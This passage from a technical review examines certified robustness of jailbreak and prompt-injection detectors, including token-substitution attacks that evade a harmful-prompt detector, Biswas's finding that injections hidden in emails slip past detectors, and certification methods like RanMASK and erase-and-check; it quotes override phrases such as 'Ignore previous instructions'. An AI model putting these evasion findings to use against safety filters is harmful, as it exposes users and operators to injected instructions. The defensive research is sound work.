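The intervals are also looser than Thapliyal claims. Thapliyal calls them exact because the model is linear, but the method treats the numbers in the state as if they could move independently. If two of these numbers copy the same embedding coordinate and the score is their difference, the score is always 0, but the method gives an interval from −2δ to 2δ.

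The certificates are still valid, because overly wide intervals can only reduce the number of texts certified. An exact interval would be as easy to compute as for the linear probe in the first section, since a linear recurrent model's score is also a weighted sum of embedding coordinates. Some of the constrained model's advantage may come from the method overestimating the width of the other model's intervals.

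### What the certified radii cover

The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that Thapliyal could certify.

| Radius δ | With the constraint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

The 18-point gap in the first row is less certain than it looks. Thapliyal trained the constrained model from three random starts and gives the standard deviation of the 59.2% as "±0.24". If that means 0.24 percentage points, the result is very stable. But Thapliyal calls the variation "moderate" and attributes it partly to the choice of checkpoint, which suggests that the figure means 24 percentage points, in which case the gap could easily be due to chance. The figures for toxic comments alone, 58.8% and 24.2%, seem to rest on very few texts, since they match 20 out of 34 and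 8 out of 33.

The results for different text lengths also conflict. In one experiment at δ = 0.0001, the unconstrained model's certified share falls to zero by 32 words, but in another it is still 42% at 64 words, which agrees with the table.

To relate these radii to changes in text, Thapliyal measured the largest coordinate difference between the embeddings of related words. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average difference between a word and the same word with a letter missing. A radius of 0.001 reaches the closest synonyms, and one of 0.005 reaches the main range of synonym distances. The constrained model therefore certifies most comments only at radii too small to cover a typical typo, and it certifies about a quarter of them at the radius that begins to cover synonyms.

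This comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the certificate covers shifts to all 64 words at once, while a typo changes only one. In a linear model, the effects of the words add up. If every position has equal weight, a comment certified at 0.0001 for shifts to all 64 words is also certified at 0.0064 for a shift to any single word, which is roughly the distance between synonyms. The single-word radius would be smaller if some positions had more weight than others. Thapliyal mentions the mismatch but doesn't calculate a single-word radius, and calls the comparison with word distances "a heuristic proxy".

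Thapliyal identifies small logit margins as the main obstacle to certifying more comments. Correctly classified toxic comments have an average score of 0.14, and at δ = 0.001 most intervals have a half-width of 0.11 to 0.18. Larger scores would therefore help, as long as the intervals didn't widen with them.

### Attacks on the harmful-prompt detector

The detector Thapliyal attacked has 54,049 parameters. It looks up each token's embedding in the table of a small language model, Mamba-130M, passes the embeddings through two recurrent layers trained with a similar penalty, averages the outputs and computes a score. A normalisation step makes the detector nonlinear, so the interval proof doesn't apply. Thapliyal acknowledges that the formal results cover only the small linear model and gives no certified share for the detector. The attacks therefore don't refute the theorem, and the 59% isn't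 evidence that the detector is robust.

By the usual measures, the detector separates its classes well. Against a threshold of 0, harmful prompts from six families of fixed attacks mostly score between 2 and 5, and benign prompts score around −1.5. The detector also caught 517 of 520 harmful requests from another benchmark. Its weakness in these tests was false alarms, since it flagged 55.7% of benign questions on sensitive subjects such as security and chemistry.

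Thapliyal then tried three adaptive attacks on "direct" prompts, which state a harmful request without any disguise.

| Attack | What the attacker may change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, using gradients | Token embeddings, by a total straight-line distance of 0.5 | Mean score fell from 3.681 to 3.675, and no prompt evaded detection |
| Token substitution, using only the detector's scores | Up to ten tokens | 93.3% evaded detection |
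| Token substitution, using gradients and scores | Up to ten tokens | 100% evaded detection |

Anyone who had seen only the first row might have concluded that the wide separation made the detector robust.

### Was the continuous attack too small or misled?

Thapliyal says the continuous attack fails because the average score of 3.7 "far exceeds" the budget of 0.5. But the budget is a distance between embeddings, and comparing it with a score requires a Lipschitz constant, which the paper doesn't give for this detector.

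The budget looks like the main reason for the failure. The attack used the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves each coordinate by about 0.01 at this setting. A ten-token prompt has 7,680 coordinates, so that step covers a straight-line distance of about 0.88, which is over the limit of 0.5. Spread over all the coordinates, the limit allows an average change of 0.006 each. In the remaining 99 steps, the attack could only search for a better direction within the same small region.

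Token substitution isn't confined to that region of radius 0.5. Lowering the score from about 3.7 to below 0 in ten replacements requires an average drop of about 0.37 per replacement, roughly 60 times the total drop from the continuous attack. The region may not contain any other prompt, which would be an example of the embedding gap.

Gradient masking is the other possible explanation. The gradients were probably informative, because the attack that used them to choose replacements succeeded on all 30 prompts. This evidence is limited because that attack also checked its best candidates against the real score, and the attack without gradients had already succeeded on 28 of the prompts.

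Thapliyal could test for masking directly with numbers the attack already produces. Comparing the drop in score that the gradient predicts for each replacement with the actual drop would show how accurate the gradients are over such distances. Thapliyal could also repeat the continuous attack with larger budgets. If the score still barely moved when the budget was as large as the distance between two words, masking would become a much more likely explanation.

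### Did the altered prompts keep their meaning?

A detector has failed only if the prompt that evades it is still harmful. Replacing one token turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", as Chen, Dong and colleagues point out in a 2025 paper discussed below, and a detector is right to let the second prompt through.

Thapliyal's attacks may have changed the meaning of the requests. The detector's score depends mostly on words such as "malware" and "weapon", so replacing those words is probably the quickest way to lower it. The gradient-free attack considered only the 15 tokens most similar to the one it replaced, but the gradient-based attack could use any token in the vocabulary. The only evidence about meaning is a plot of semantic similarity against the share of tokens changed. Thapliyal doesn't report testing whether a language model would still carry out the original request.

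The 93.3% and 100% are therefore upper limits on how often these attacks produced a harmful prompt that got through. They still show that nearly all the direct prompts have an input margin of ten token replacements or fewer, if any replacement counts.

Both substitution attacks failed on every prompt wrapped in a longer template, such as a role-playing scenario. Thapliyal suggests that templates spread the harmful signal over many positions. A simpler factor may be that the detector averages over tokens, so each replacement matters less in a longer prompt. Ten replacements could change two-thirds of a 15-token prompt but only a fifteenth of a 150-token one. The attacks' failure doesn't show that the detector would withstand 50 replacements.

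Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, checked whether altered attacks still worked. Biswas had a language model reword 91 prompt injections to look innocuous and, for each detector, kept the version of each injection that it scored lowest. The share that the Prompt-Guard-2 detector missed rose from 59.3% to 98.9%. But when Biswas gave the reworded injections to a language model, only 15.4% changed its behaviour as intended, compared with 38.5% of the originals.

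Other figures in the study suggest that this rewording didn't help the attacker overall. In a larger set with the same mix of categories, the share of injections that both evaded Prompt-Guard-2 and worked on the same language model fell from 23% to 15.4% after rewording. For a second detector, ProtectAI-v2, the share fell from 29% to 16.5%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the falls could be partly chance, and an attacker could use whichever version worked. Still, detection rates alone would have made the reworded attack look much stronger.

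### How much does a failed text attack show?

Text attacks can fail even on an undefended model because it is hard to search for adversarial text, whereas image attacks often fail because a defence interferes with the gradients.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tests whether existing attacks can find adversarial texts that are known to exist. The researchers used brute force to find short texts that made the language model GPT-2 produce a particular unlikely token, then gave two existing attacks the same task. The better attack solved 11.1% of the cases, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The other solved 3.1% and 9.5%.

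GPT-2 generates text instead of classifying it, so these rates may not carry over to detectors. But if an attack finds only 11.1% of the adversarial texts that exist, a measured success rate of 5% could mean that 45% of inputs are vulnerable.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that text attacks like the leading one at the time, which needed 513,000 model evaluations over two models, took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. They also tested a filter that rejects text a language model finds improbable, and it caught practically all the attack's output, which was mostly gibberish. When they changed the attack to favour more natural text, the attack could seldom evade a stricter version of the filter and still work.

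They took this to suggest that filters might work better for text than they had for images, but warned that text optimisers could improve quickly. Not all text detectors are this hard to attack, either. Thapliyal's detector failed within ten replacements, perhaps because its score is a fairly simple function of the token embeddings, which makes replacing one token at a time an effective search.

The improbable-text filter did much worse two years later, when Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested a defence of this type with a stronger white-box attack. Its robustness was 0% on all three language models they tried, and three other defences without randomness had robustness of 0% to 2%. The attack was stronger largely because it fixed a fault in the code of earlier attacks. Those attacks sometimes divided the text into tokens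 differently during the search than the model did when it read the result, so a text that worked in the search could fail in use. Correcting this lowered the measured robustness of most of these defences by more than 30 percentage points.

The same attack was much less successful against defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the text before classifying it. These kept 62% to 88% robustness when the attacker could add 20 tokens. Chen and colleagues don't believe these figures, arguing that 20 tokens are enough to add "do not answer this question", which can legitimately change the label from harmful to safe, so a good detector shouldn't be robust to every such addition. They think the randomness made adversarial texts harder for the attack to find but didn't remove them.

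This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how robust the randomised detectors are. A detector's label could also stay the same because it kept flagging requests that the added text had made harmless.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 recent defences, including detectors built on BERT-type encoders, using attacks adapted to each. They report attack success rates above 90% for most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero.

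### Attacks missing from the sample

A detector that has learned to recognise one kind of attack may already place another kind among benign texts in its embedding space, so an attacker doesn't always have to search for a weakness near a known attack.

Biswas tested three released injection detectors, all fine-tuned encoders, and fixed each one's threshold at the level that flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts. The table compares standalone jailbreaks with instructions hidden in emails and tables. The hidden instructions contain no harmful wording, but they make a language model do something other than its assigned task, such as translating its answer.

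| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | AUC for jailbreaks | Hidden instructions missed | AUC for hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.6% | 0.986 | 69.3% | 0.424 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 1.0% | 0.993 | 69.3% | 0.625 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 8.3% | 0.955 | 96.7% | 0.585 |

A researcher who sampled only jailbreaks would find two well-separated classes, but the same detectors barely distinguish documents with hidden instructions from clean ones, and ProtectAI-v2 tends to score the clean documents as more suspicious. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. When Biswas set the threshold using the clean documents, again allowing 1% false alarms, the detectors missed 96% to 100% of the hidden instructions.

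A separate experiment varied the wording of an instruction and whether it stood alone or inside a document. ProtectAI-v2 gave benign-worded instructions an average attack probability of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 when they were inside documents. For the instructions inside documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model averaged 0.005 and the smaller one 0.003. Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to the content of the text and not to the presence of an inserted instruction.

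Biswas didn't measure the minimum class distance Δ for either kind of attack, but did compare sets of attacks in the embedding space of a sentence encoder. A simple classifier could tell the baseline direct injections from each of the other attack sets almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00. This held for both jailbreaks, which the detectors usually caught, and hidden instructions, which they usually missed. How well the encoder separated new attacks from the baseline therefore did not predict whether a detector would miss them.

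The missed attacks also had large margins on the benign side. Their average attack probability was between 0.001 and 0.007, or a logit margin of about 5 to 7. An operator who sent only low-margin inputs to a human reviewer would not catch them.

Part of this confidence follows from the low thresholds, as Biswas acknowledges. They were between 0.004 and 0.028, and any attack a detector missed had to score below its threshold. The missed attacks were only about 0.7 to 3.4 logits from the thresholds, closer than they were to a probability of 0.5. But lowering the thresholds to catch them would also flag many more clean documents, and ProtectAI-v2 already flagged 39.7% of clean documents.

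When Biswas ran the injections on two language models, those that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had missed succeeded 38% to 44% of the time, about as often as those the classifiers had caught.

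## Which guarantees cover edits to the text itself?

Thapliyal's interval bounds cover small shifts in token embeddings, but the attacks that beat the harmful-prompt detector replaced whole tokens. A certificate against those attacks must cover a set of altered texts, such as every text that differs from the original in at most two words. Several methods can prove such a guarantee without checking every text in the set.

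### Drawing a box around a word's synonyms

Jia et al. (2019) and Huang et al. (2019) let the attacker replace any number of words, as long as each replacement is on a list of synonyms that the defender knows.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, explain how both methods avoid checking every combination of synonyms. The methods enclose the embeddings of a word and its synonyms in a region, then calculate bounds on the network's output that hold for every point in that region. This calculation, called interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest value of each coordinate and computes new bounds after each layer. If the lower bound on the predicted label's score is above the upper bound for every other label, no combination of listed synonyms can change the prediction. This proof is deterministic and takes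 little more computation than running the network.

The intervals can be much too wide because the method, like Thapliyal's, treats the coordinates as independent. For example, if a word has the embedding (1, 0), its only synonym has (0, 1), and the score is the sum of the coordinates, then both words score 1. But the box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the method gives a range from 0 to 2. Later layers can widen the range further, and Zeng and colleagues report that the approach is hard to scale to networks as large as BERT.

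SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) covers the same kind of synonym list but works with BERT. It makes many copies of the text with randomly chosen synonyms, classifies each copy and takes a vote.

All these certificates apply only when the attacker picks replacements from the defender's list. Zeng and colleagues call this unrealistic, because some attacks use up to 50 synonyms per word, generate replacements with a language model, or misspell words. A single replacement from outside the list puts the edited text outside the perturbation set.

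### Voting on masked copies

Zeng and colleagues' own method, RanMASK, replaces a random selection of words with a blank marker, has a classifier label what remains, repeats this many times and returns the label with the most votes. It doesn't need a list of allowed substitutions, and the attacker may replace up to d words with anything.

If a harmful prompt has 20 words and each copy shows two of them and hides the rest, there are 190 possible copies. If an attacker replaces five words, 105 of those copies show only words from the other 15. These copies are identical before and after the attack, so the attacker can change the classifier's votes on only the remaining 85.

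Suppose the classifier labels 181 of the 190 copies of the original prompt "harmful". Even if the attack changes all 85 votes it can affect, at least 96 copies keep that label, which is a majority. The prediction is therefore certified for any five replacements. The certificate doesn't extend to six, because the attacker can then affect 99 copies, which could leave only 82 votes for "harmful".

For a text of h words with k left visible, the general bound is

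p(x′) ≥ p(x) − Δ_d, where Δ_d = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k).

Here p is the share of copies that vote for the original label, x′ is the altered text, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The label cannot change if p(x) − Δ_d is above one half. (Δ_d is a share of copies, unrelated to the minimum class distance Δ.) The proof makes no assumption about the classifier that labels the copies, so it requires no Lipschitz constant or distance between embeddings.

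Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound by multiplying Δ_d by β, the share of affected copies that voted for the original label, because an attack can only remove votes the label already had. But β depends on which words the attacker replaces. Zeng and colleagues approximate it by the overall vote share p(x), as does *MaskPure* (2024), a related defence.

This approximation can certify edits that would change the classification. Suppose that 152 of the 190 copies, or 80%, vote "harmful", and the attacker replaces four words, which affects 70 copies. If 80% of those 70 voted "harmful", the attack could remove 56 votes, leaving a majority of 96, so four words would be certified. But an attacker would replace revealing words such as "malware", and copies that show those words are more likely than average to vote "harmful". If all 70 did, only 82 votes would remain, which is less than a majority.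 Setting β to 1 avoids this problem but certifies three words instead of four in this example.

### How much of the text must the classifier do without?

Masking can certify d replacements only if more than half the copies hide all d replaced words. If each copy hides a share ρ of the words, the share of copies that hide all d is at most ρᵈ. This limits how many replacements masking can certify, however good the classifier is.

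*MaskPure* gives RanMASK's results on AG News, a set of news articles sorted into four topics. The radius is the largest number of replaced words certified for more than half of the articles. The last column shows the ceiling calculated from ρᵈ.

| Words hidden | Accuracy | Reported radius (words) | Ceiling (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 |
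| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |

The first three radii are above the ceiling, so they can't follow from the bound. At 40% masking, one replaced word is visible in 60% of copies, so an attacker could switch the votes of all those copies to one other topic. The radius of five words at 90% masking, which Zeng and colleagues emphasise, is consistent with the ceiling. They also certified a radius of two words on SST-2, a set of short movie reviews.

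Accuracy stays surprisingly high when the classifier sees only a tenth of each article, probably because many individual words reveal the topic. But a prompt injection may depend on a single short phrase, and a classifier that sees three scattered words of a 30-word email will often miss that phrase. Larger radii make this worse, because certifying ten replacements requires hiding at least 93% of the words, and certifying 20 requires hiding almost 97%.

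The bound also assumes that the altered text has the same number of words. RS-Del (2023) covers insertions by deleting words at random instead of masking them, so an inserted word that gets deleted leaves no gap. If the method deletes each word with probability 0.9, it deletes all m inserted words with probability 0.9ᵐ, and when it does, the remaining text has the same distribution as it would for the original. The vote share for the altered text is therefore at least 0.9ᵐ × p(x). If p(x) is 95%, the share after six insertions is at least 50.5%, still a majority.

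### Proofs that hold with 95% confidence

Long texts have too many possible masks to check them all. A 100-word prompt with ten visible words has about 1.7 × 10¹³. RanMASK therefore samples some of them and calculates a lower confidence limit for p(x), so its certificate is probabilistic.

Suppose the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 sampled copies of the 20-word prompt "harmful". The observed share is 95%, but the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 93.7%. This lower limit certifies four replacements, while a true share of 95% would certify five. The uncertainty comes from the defender's random sampling, which the attacker cannot influence without controlling the random numbers. But with a 5% risk for each text, an operator who certifies 2,000 texts may have up to about 100 invalid certificates on average.

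For short texts, sampling is often unnecessary. Checking all 190 copies of the 20-word prompt gives p(x) exactly and takes less computation than 1,000 samples. When five of 20 words are masked, there are 15,504 possible results. Zeng and colleagues, who consider full enumeration infeasible, give the number as 1,860,480 because they count each set of five words once for every order in which the words could be chosen.

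### Two certificates for language models from 2026

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts masking to large language models. A language model picks the most informative words of the input. The method then masks some of these words, fills the gaps with similar words, embeds the resulting sentences and keeps only the largest cluster. ChatGPT-3.5 labels the sentences in that cluster, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

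The average certified radius was 3.51 words on AG News, compared with 2.78 for RanMASK on the same model. It was 1.58 words on SST-2 (RanMASK: 1.24) and 1.16 on school mathematics problems (RanMASK: 0.80). Two word-level and character-level attacks still succeeded on 27% to 41% of texts.

These radii depend on several unproven steps. Wang and colleagues set their counterpart of β to p(x), which they say assumes that the classifier's vote is roughly independent of whether a replaced word is visible. They calculate the radius for the shortened text, but one edit to the original could change which words the language model selects. Their proof covers the votes of all copies, but the algorithm counts only those in the largest cluster, and an attack may change which cluster is largest.

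The way the method fills gaps could be a more serious problem. The proof requires two copies to be identical whenever the replaced words are hidden. Wang and colleagues' description suggests that the method fills a gap with a synonym of the hidden word. If so, the hidden word still influences the copy, and the two copies can differ.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, fine-tune Llama-3 to judge prompts with random tokens missing. They hide only parts of the user's text and leave the system prompt and formatting untouched. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on benign prompts.

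The published certificate overstates robustness. With two labels, its condition certifies a radius whenever p(x) is greater than Δ_d, but the label is safe only if p(x) exceeds Δ_d by more than one half. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each of ten copies shows a different token, and six copies vote "harmful". The published condition certifies the label against five replacements, but an attacker can change it by replacing two of the six tokens that produced those votes with harmless ones, which leaves four "harmful" votes out of ten.

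Cheng and colleagues also describe the certificate as deterministic, although their algorithm estimates the vote shares from random samples, typically at 99.9% confidence.

### Dividing a margin by the effect of one edit

A margin can also certify edits directly if we know how much one edit can change the score. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) develops this approach for convolutional classifiers, which read text through short sliding windows. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The paper's Lipschitz constant limits how much the classifier's output can change per unit of this distance.

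A small example shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose a classifier gives every pair of neighbouring words a score between 0 and 1, adds the scores, and labels the text an attack if the total is above 3. Replacing a word changes at most two pairs. Inserting a word between two others removes one pair and creates two, and deleting a word does the reverse. So a single edit can change the total by at most 2, whatever the words are and however many edits came before. A text with a total of 7.5 is 4.5 above the boundary, and two edits can lower the total by at most 4, so they can't change its label.

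This is the closest valid version of the argument that a large margin means robustness. It uses the distance to the boundary and adds the bound that the minimum class distance lacks. Certifying a text takes one evaluation of the classifier and no sampling. But the bound is small only because each word affects just its neighbours. In a transformer, one edit can change the output at every position, so a useful bound is much harder to prove.

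### Erasing everything the attacker might have added

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful prompt without changing the prompt itself. Some jailbreaks do this by appending a string of apparent gibberish. Their defence, erase-and-check, removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It runs a safety filter on the full text and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

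If the attacker appended seven tokens, the version with seven tokens removed is the original harmful prompt. A filter that flags the original will therefore flag at least one version, whatever the seven tokens were. The share of harmful prompts certified equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts.

With Llama 2 as the filter, this share was 92% on a benchmark of harmful requests. When d was 20, the procedure also labelled 94% of safe prompts correctly. A fine-tuned DistilBERT filter raised the two figures to 100% and 98%.

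The method certifies so much because it needs only one clean copy, while a majority vote needs more than half. Kumar and colleagues can use the weaker requirement because they don't guarantee that safe prompts won't be flagged, reasoning that attackers rarely want to get safe prompts flagged.

The price is more computation and more false alarms. The table counts the filter runs needed for a 100-token prompt.

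| What the attacker may add | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | about 167,000 |
| Up to 20 tokens scattered anywhere | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Every run is another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with a probability of 0.3%, independently, 21 runs would block 6% of safe prompts and 1,800 would block nearly all of them. Real errors are correlated because the versions resemble each other, but Kumar and colleagues still found that accuracy fell as they checked more versions. Training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts reduced the problem enough to certify against inserted blocks of 30 tokens.

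The certificate doesn't cover attacks that change a word of the request itself. It also doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter misses even when they are unaltered, such as many of the hidden instructions in Biswas's tests.

### Flagging a prompt on one vote in a hundred

Chen and colleagues, whose attacks on randomised detectors had mostly failed, also calculated guarantees for those detectors. Their detector is a language model prompted to judge whether a request is harmful. They add random noise to many copies of the request and flag the request if the average verdict is above a threshold τ, which needn't be one half.

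For masking, they get the same kind of bound as before. If each token is hidden with a probability of q and the attacker replaces d tokens,

p(x′) ≥ p(x) − (1 − qᵈ).

They prove that nobody can improve on this using only p(x). For other kinds of noise, they find the worst possible classifier by solving a knapsack problem. Each noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original text and whose value is its probability under the altered text. The solver selects items with a total weight of p(x) and the lowest possible total value.

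The table shows average certified radii on harmful requests from AdvBench, the source of Kumar and colleagues' harmful prompts. The noise changed a tenth of the tokens or characters on average.

| Detector | Masked tokens | Random tokens | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |
| Human ceiling | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

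The last row gives the human ceiling, an estimate of how large a certified radius should be, given that changing one token can turn a request about a bomb into one about a cake. GPT-4o's certified radius is close to this ceiling, so a much larger radius would be a mistake for these requests. Chen and colleagues found a wider gap between the certified radius and the ceiling on longer requests.

A radius of two tokens with so little noise is possible only because the threshold is very low. Both replaced tokens are hidden in 1% of copies, so the bound can't guarantee a vote share above 1% after the attack. The detector must therefore flag a request even if only about one copy in a hundred looks harmful. Chen and colleagues' prompt makes this feasible, since the detector had no false positives on several sets of normal requests. But if the true share is 1%, an operator who checks 100 copies has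 a 37% chance of seeing no flagged copy.

For appended suffixes, Chen and colleagues hid a quarter of the tokens on average and certified a radius of 6.57 tokens for Llama-3-8B. Replacing tokens at random gave 6.41, which the abstract attributes to GPT-4o and the results section to Llama-3-8B. When a quarter of the tokens are hidden, a six-token suffix is completely hidden in only one copy out of 4,096, so proving a radius of six by sampling with 95% confidence would take roughly 12,000 copies of the original request, all flagged. Hiding half the tokens raised the radius to 12.35. If the method hides every suffix token, the radius becomes infinite because the detector reads only the start of the prompt. Chen and colleagues consider this undesirable, since added words can change what a request means.

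### Should a certificate count how far each word moves?

All the token-counting methods treat replacing "ignore" with "disregard" the same as replacing it with "banana". *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) argues that this makes the guarantees coarse, because the two edits can move the token's embedding by very different amounts. Its method, DCRS, selects a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. The resulting certificate depends on both how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move.

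A simplified calculation, which is not the paper's theorem, shows what this can gain. If 80% of copies of the 20-word prompt vote "harmful", with two words visible in each copy, counting words certifies three replacements. The calculation then adds noise with a standard deviation of σ to every coordinate of the visible embeddings and assumes that the vote share is still 80%. If the attacker's replacements move the two visible embeddings by no more than σ/2 in total, the noise hides most of the difference, and no classifier's vote share can change by more than about 20 percentage points. The attacker could replace all 20 words with such close neighbours, and at least 60% of copies would still vote "harmful".

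The argument is sound, and it gives embedding distance a legitimate role in a certificate. The certificate uses the distance that the attacker's edit moves the input, not the minimum distance between classes after encoding. Because the added noise limits how quickly the vote share can change, there is no need to calculate the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

The certificate covers altered texts if the number of changed tokens and the distance the embeddings move both stay within set limits. For suffix attacks, DCRS first pads the prompt with dummy tokens, so that a suffix replaces padding instead of adding tokens. It can then certify against a suffix with any content, but only under a fixed-length threat model, which excludes suffixes longer than the padding. The attacker's tokens may also be far from the dummy token in embedding space, so measuring distance may help less than it does for synonyms.

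The embedding gap that Casadio and colleagues describe applies here too. If no other token lies within the permitted distance of "ignore", the continuous part of the certificate does not cover replacing that word with any other token.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations* (2026) also combines discrete and continuous noise, for safety filters that read text and images together. The continuous changes are to the image, and the text is still treated as discrete tokens.

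### What if the attack doesn't break when scrambled?

*SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts randomised smoothing to protect a language model that generates answers. It randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt, generates an answer to each, and follows the majority on whether the answers are jailbroken. The guarantee assumes that an adversarial suffix is "k-unstable", meaning it always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Zeng and colleagues' bound with β set to 1 needs no such assumption about the attack.

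Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. Attack success declined gradually as they changed more characters and did not drop to zero. For one type of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3%. For another type, the floor was 4.3%.

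The original assumption that every sufficiently scrambled attack fails makes the defence look better than it is, so it is too optimistic, although they call it "overly conservative". Their replacement allows a scrambled attack to succeed with a probability of up to ε. In their example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 of the prompt's characters at random. They set k to 6 and ε to 5%. Each copy then stops the attack with a probability of at least about 93%, and a vote over ten copies stops it more than 99.9% of the time, above their target of 95%.

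This calculation is valid only if the 5% holds for each attack separately, but the curve gives an average over many attacks. If 5% of attacks survived every change and the other 95% survived none, the average would be the same. Voting would then stop only 95% of attacks, however many copies it used.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and they estimate ε from two existing attack methods. Their result is a forecast for attacks like those they measured, not a certificate in the sense used here, because an attacker can look for suffixes that survive scrambling. Chen and colleagues' bound for random characters, in the table above, holds for every attack within its radius, but it certifies a safety detector's verdict, not the answers a language model generates.

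### Small radii and free rewrites

An attacker can also rewrite the whole text. "Set aside what you were told earlier" has the same purpose as "Ignore previous instructions" but shares no words with it, and changing one into the other takes seven word edits. Apart from those for suffixes, the average radii given above for language models are all below four words, tokens or characters. A synonym list wouldn't cover this rewrite, because the new sentence has a different structure. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, make a similar point about fluent role-play jailbreaks, which contain no separate adversarial string to erase or scramble.

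Increasing the radius to seven wouldn't solve this. Every text of up to seven words is within seven edits of "Ignore previous instructions", so a filter with that certificate would have to block them all, including "Please summarise this email for me". Counting edits can't separate paraphrases from unrelated texts at this distance. A guarantee against rewrites therefore needs a different perturbation set, and nobody has yet defined one that matches meaning.

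The table compares the methods. "Conditional" means that the guarantee depends on an assumption that the method doesn't prove.

| Method | Perturbation set | Strength of guarantee | Largest model tested | Uses embedding distance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues; Huang and colleagues) | Any combination of listed synonyms | Deterministic | Networks smaller than BERT | Yes, as boxes around token embeddings |
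| SAFER | Any combination of listed synonyms | Probabilistic | BERT | No |
| RanMASK (Zeng and colleagues) | Any replacement of up to d words | Probabilistic with β = 1, otherwise conditional | ChatGPT-3.5, in Wang and colleagues' comparison | No |
| RS-Del | Up to d insertions, deletions or substitutions | Probabilistic | A malware classifier | No |
| CluCERT (Wang and colleagues) | Replacements in a shortened version of the text | Conditional | ChatGPT-3.5 | Only to filter the copies |
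| Token ablation (Cheng and colleagues) | Replacements in the user's part of the prompt | Published condition is invalid | Llama-3 | No |
| Lipschitz bound (Abad Rocamora and colleagues) | Up to d insertions, deletions or substitutions | Deterministic | Convolutional networks | No, it uses the logit margin and a limit per edit |
| Erase-and-check (Kumar and colleagues) | Up to d added tokens | Deterministic if the filter is | Llama 2 | No |
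| Knapsack bounds (Chen and colleagues) | Up to d replaced tokens or characters, or a suffix | Probabilistic | GPT-4o | No |
| DCRS | Limited number of changed tokens and limited movement of their embeddings | Probabilistic | Generative language models | Yes, for the attacker's edits |
| SmoothLLM, revised by Kumarappan and Mehrotra | Suffixes that behave like those already measured | Conditional | Llama 2 and Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | No |
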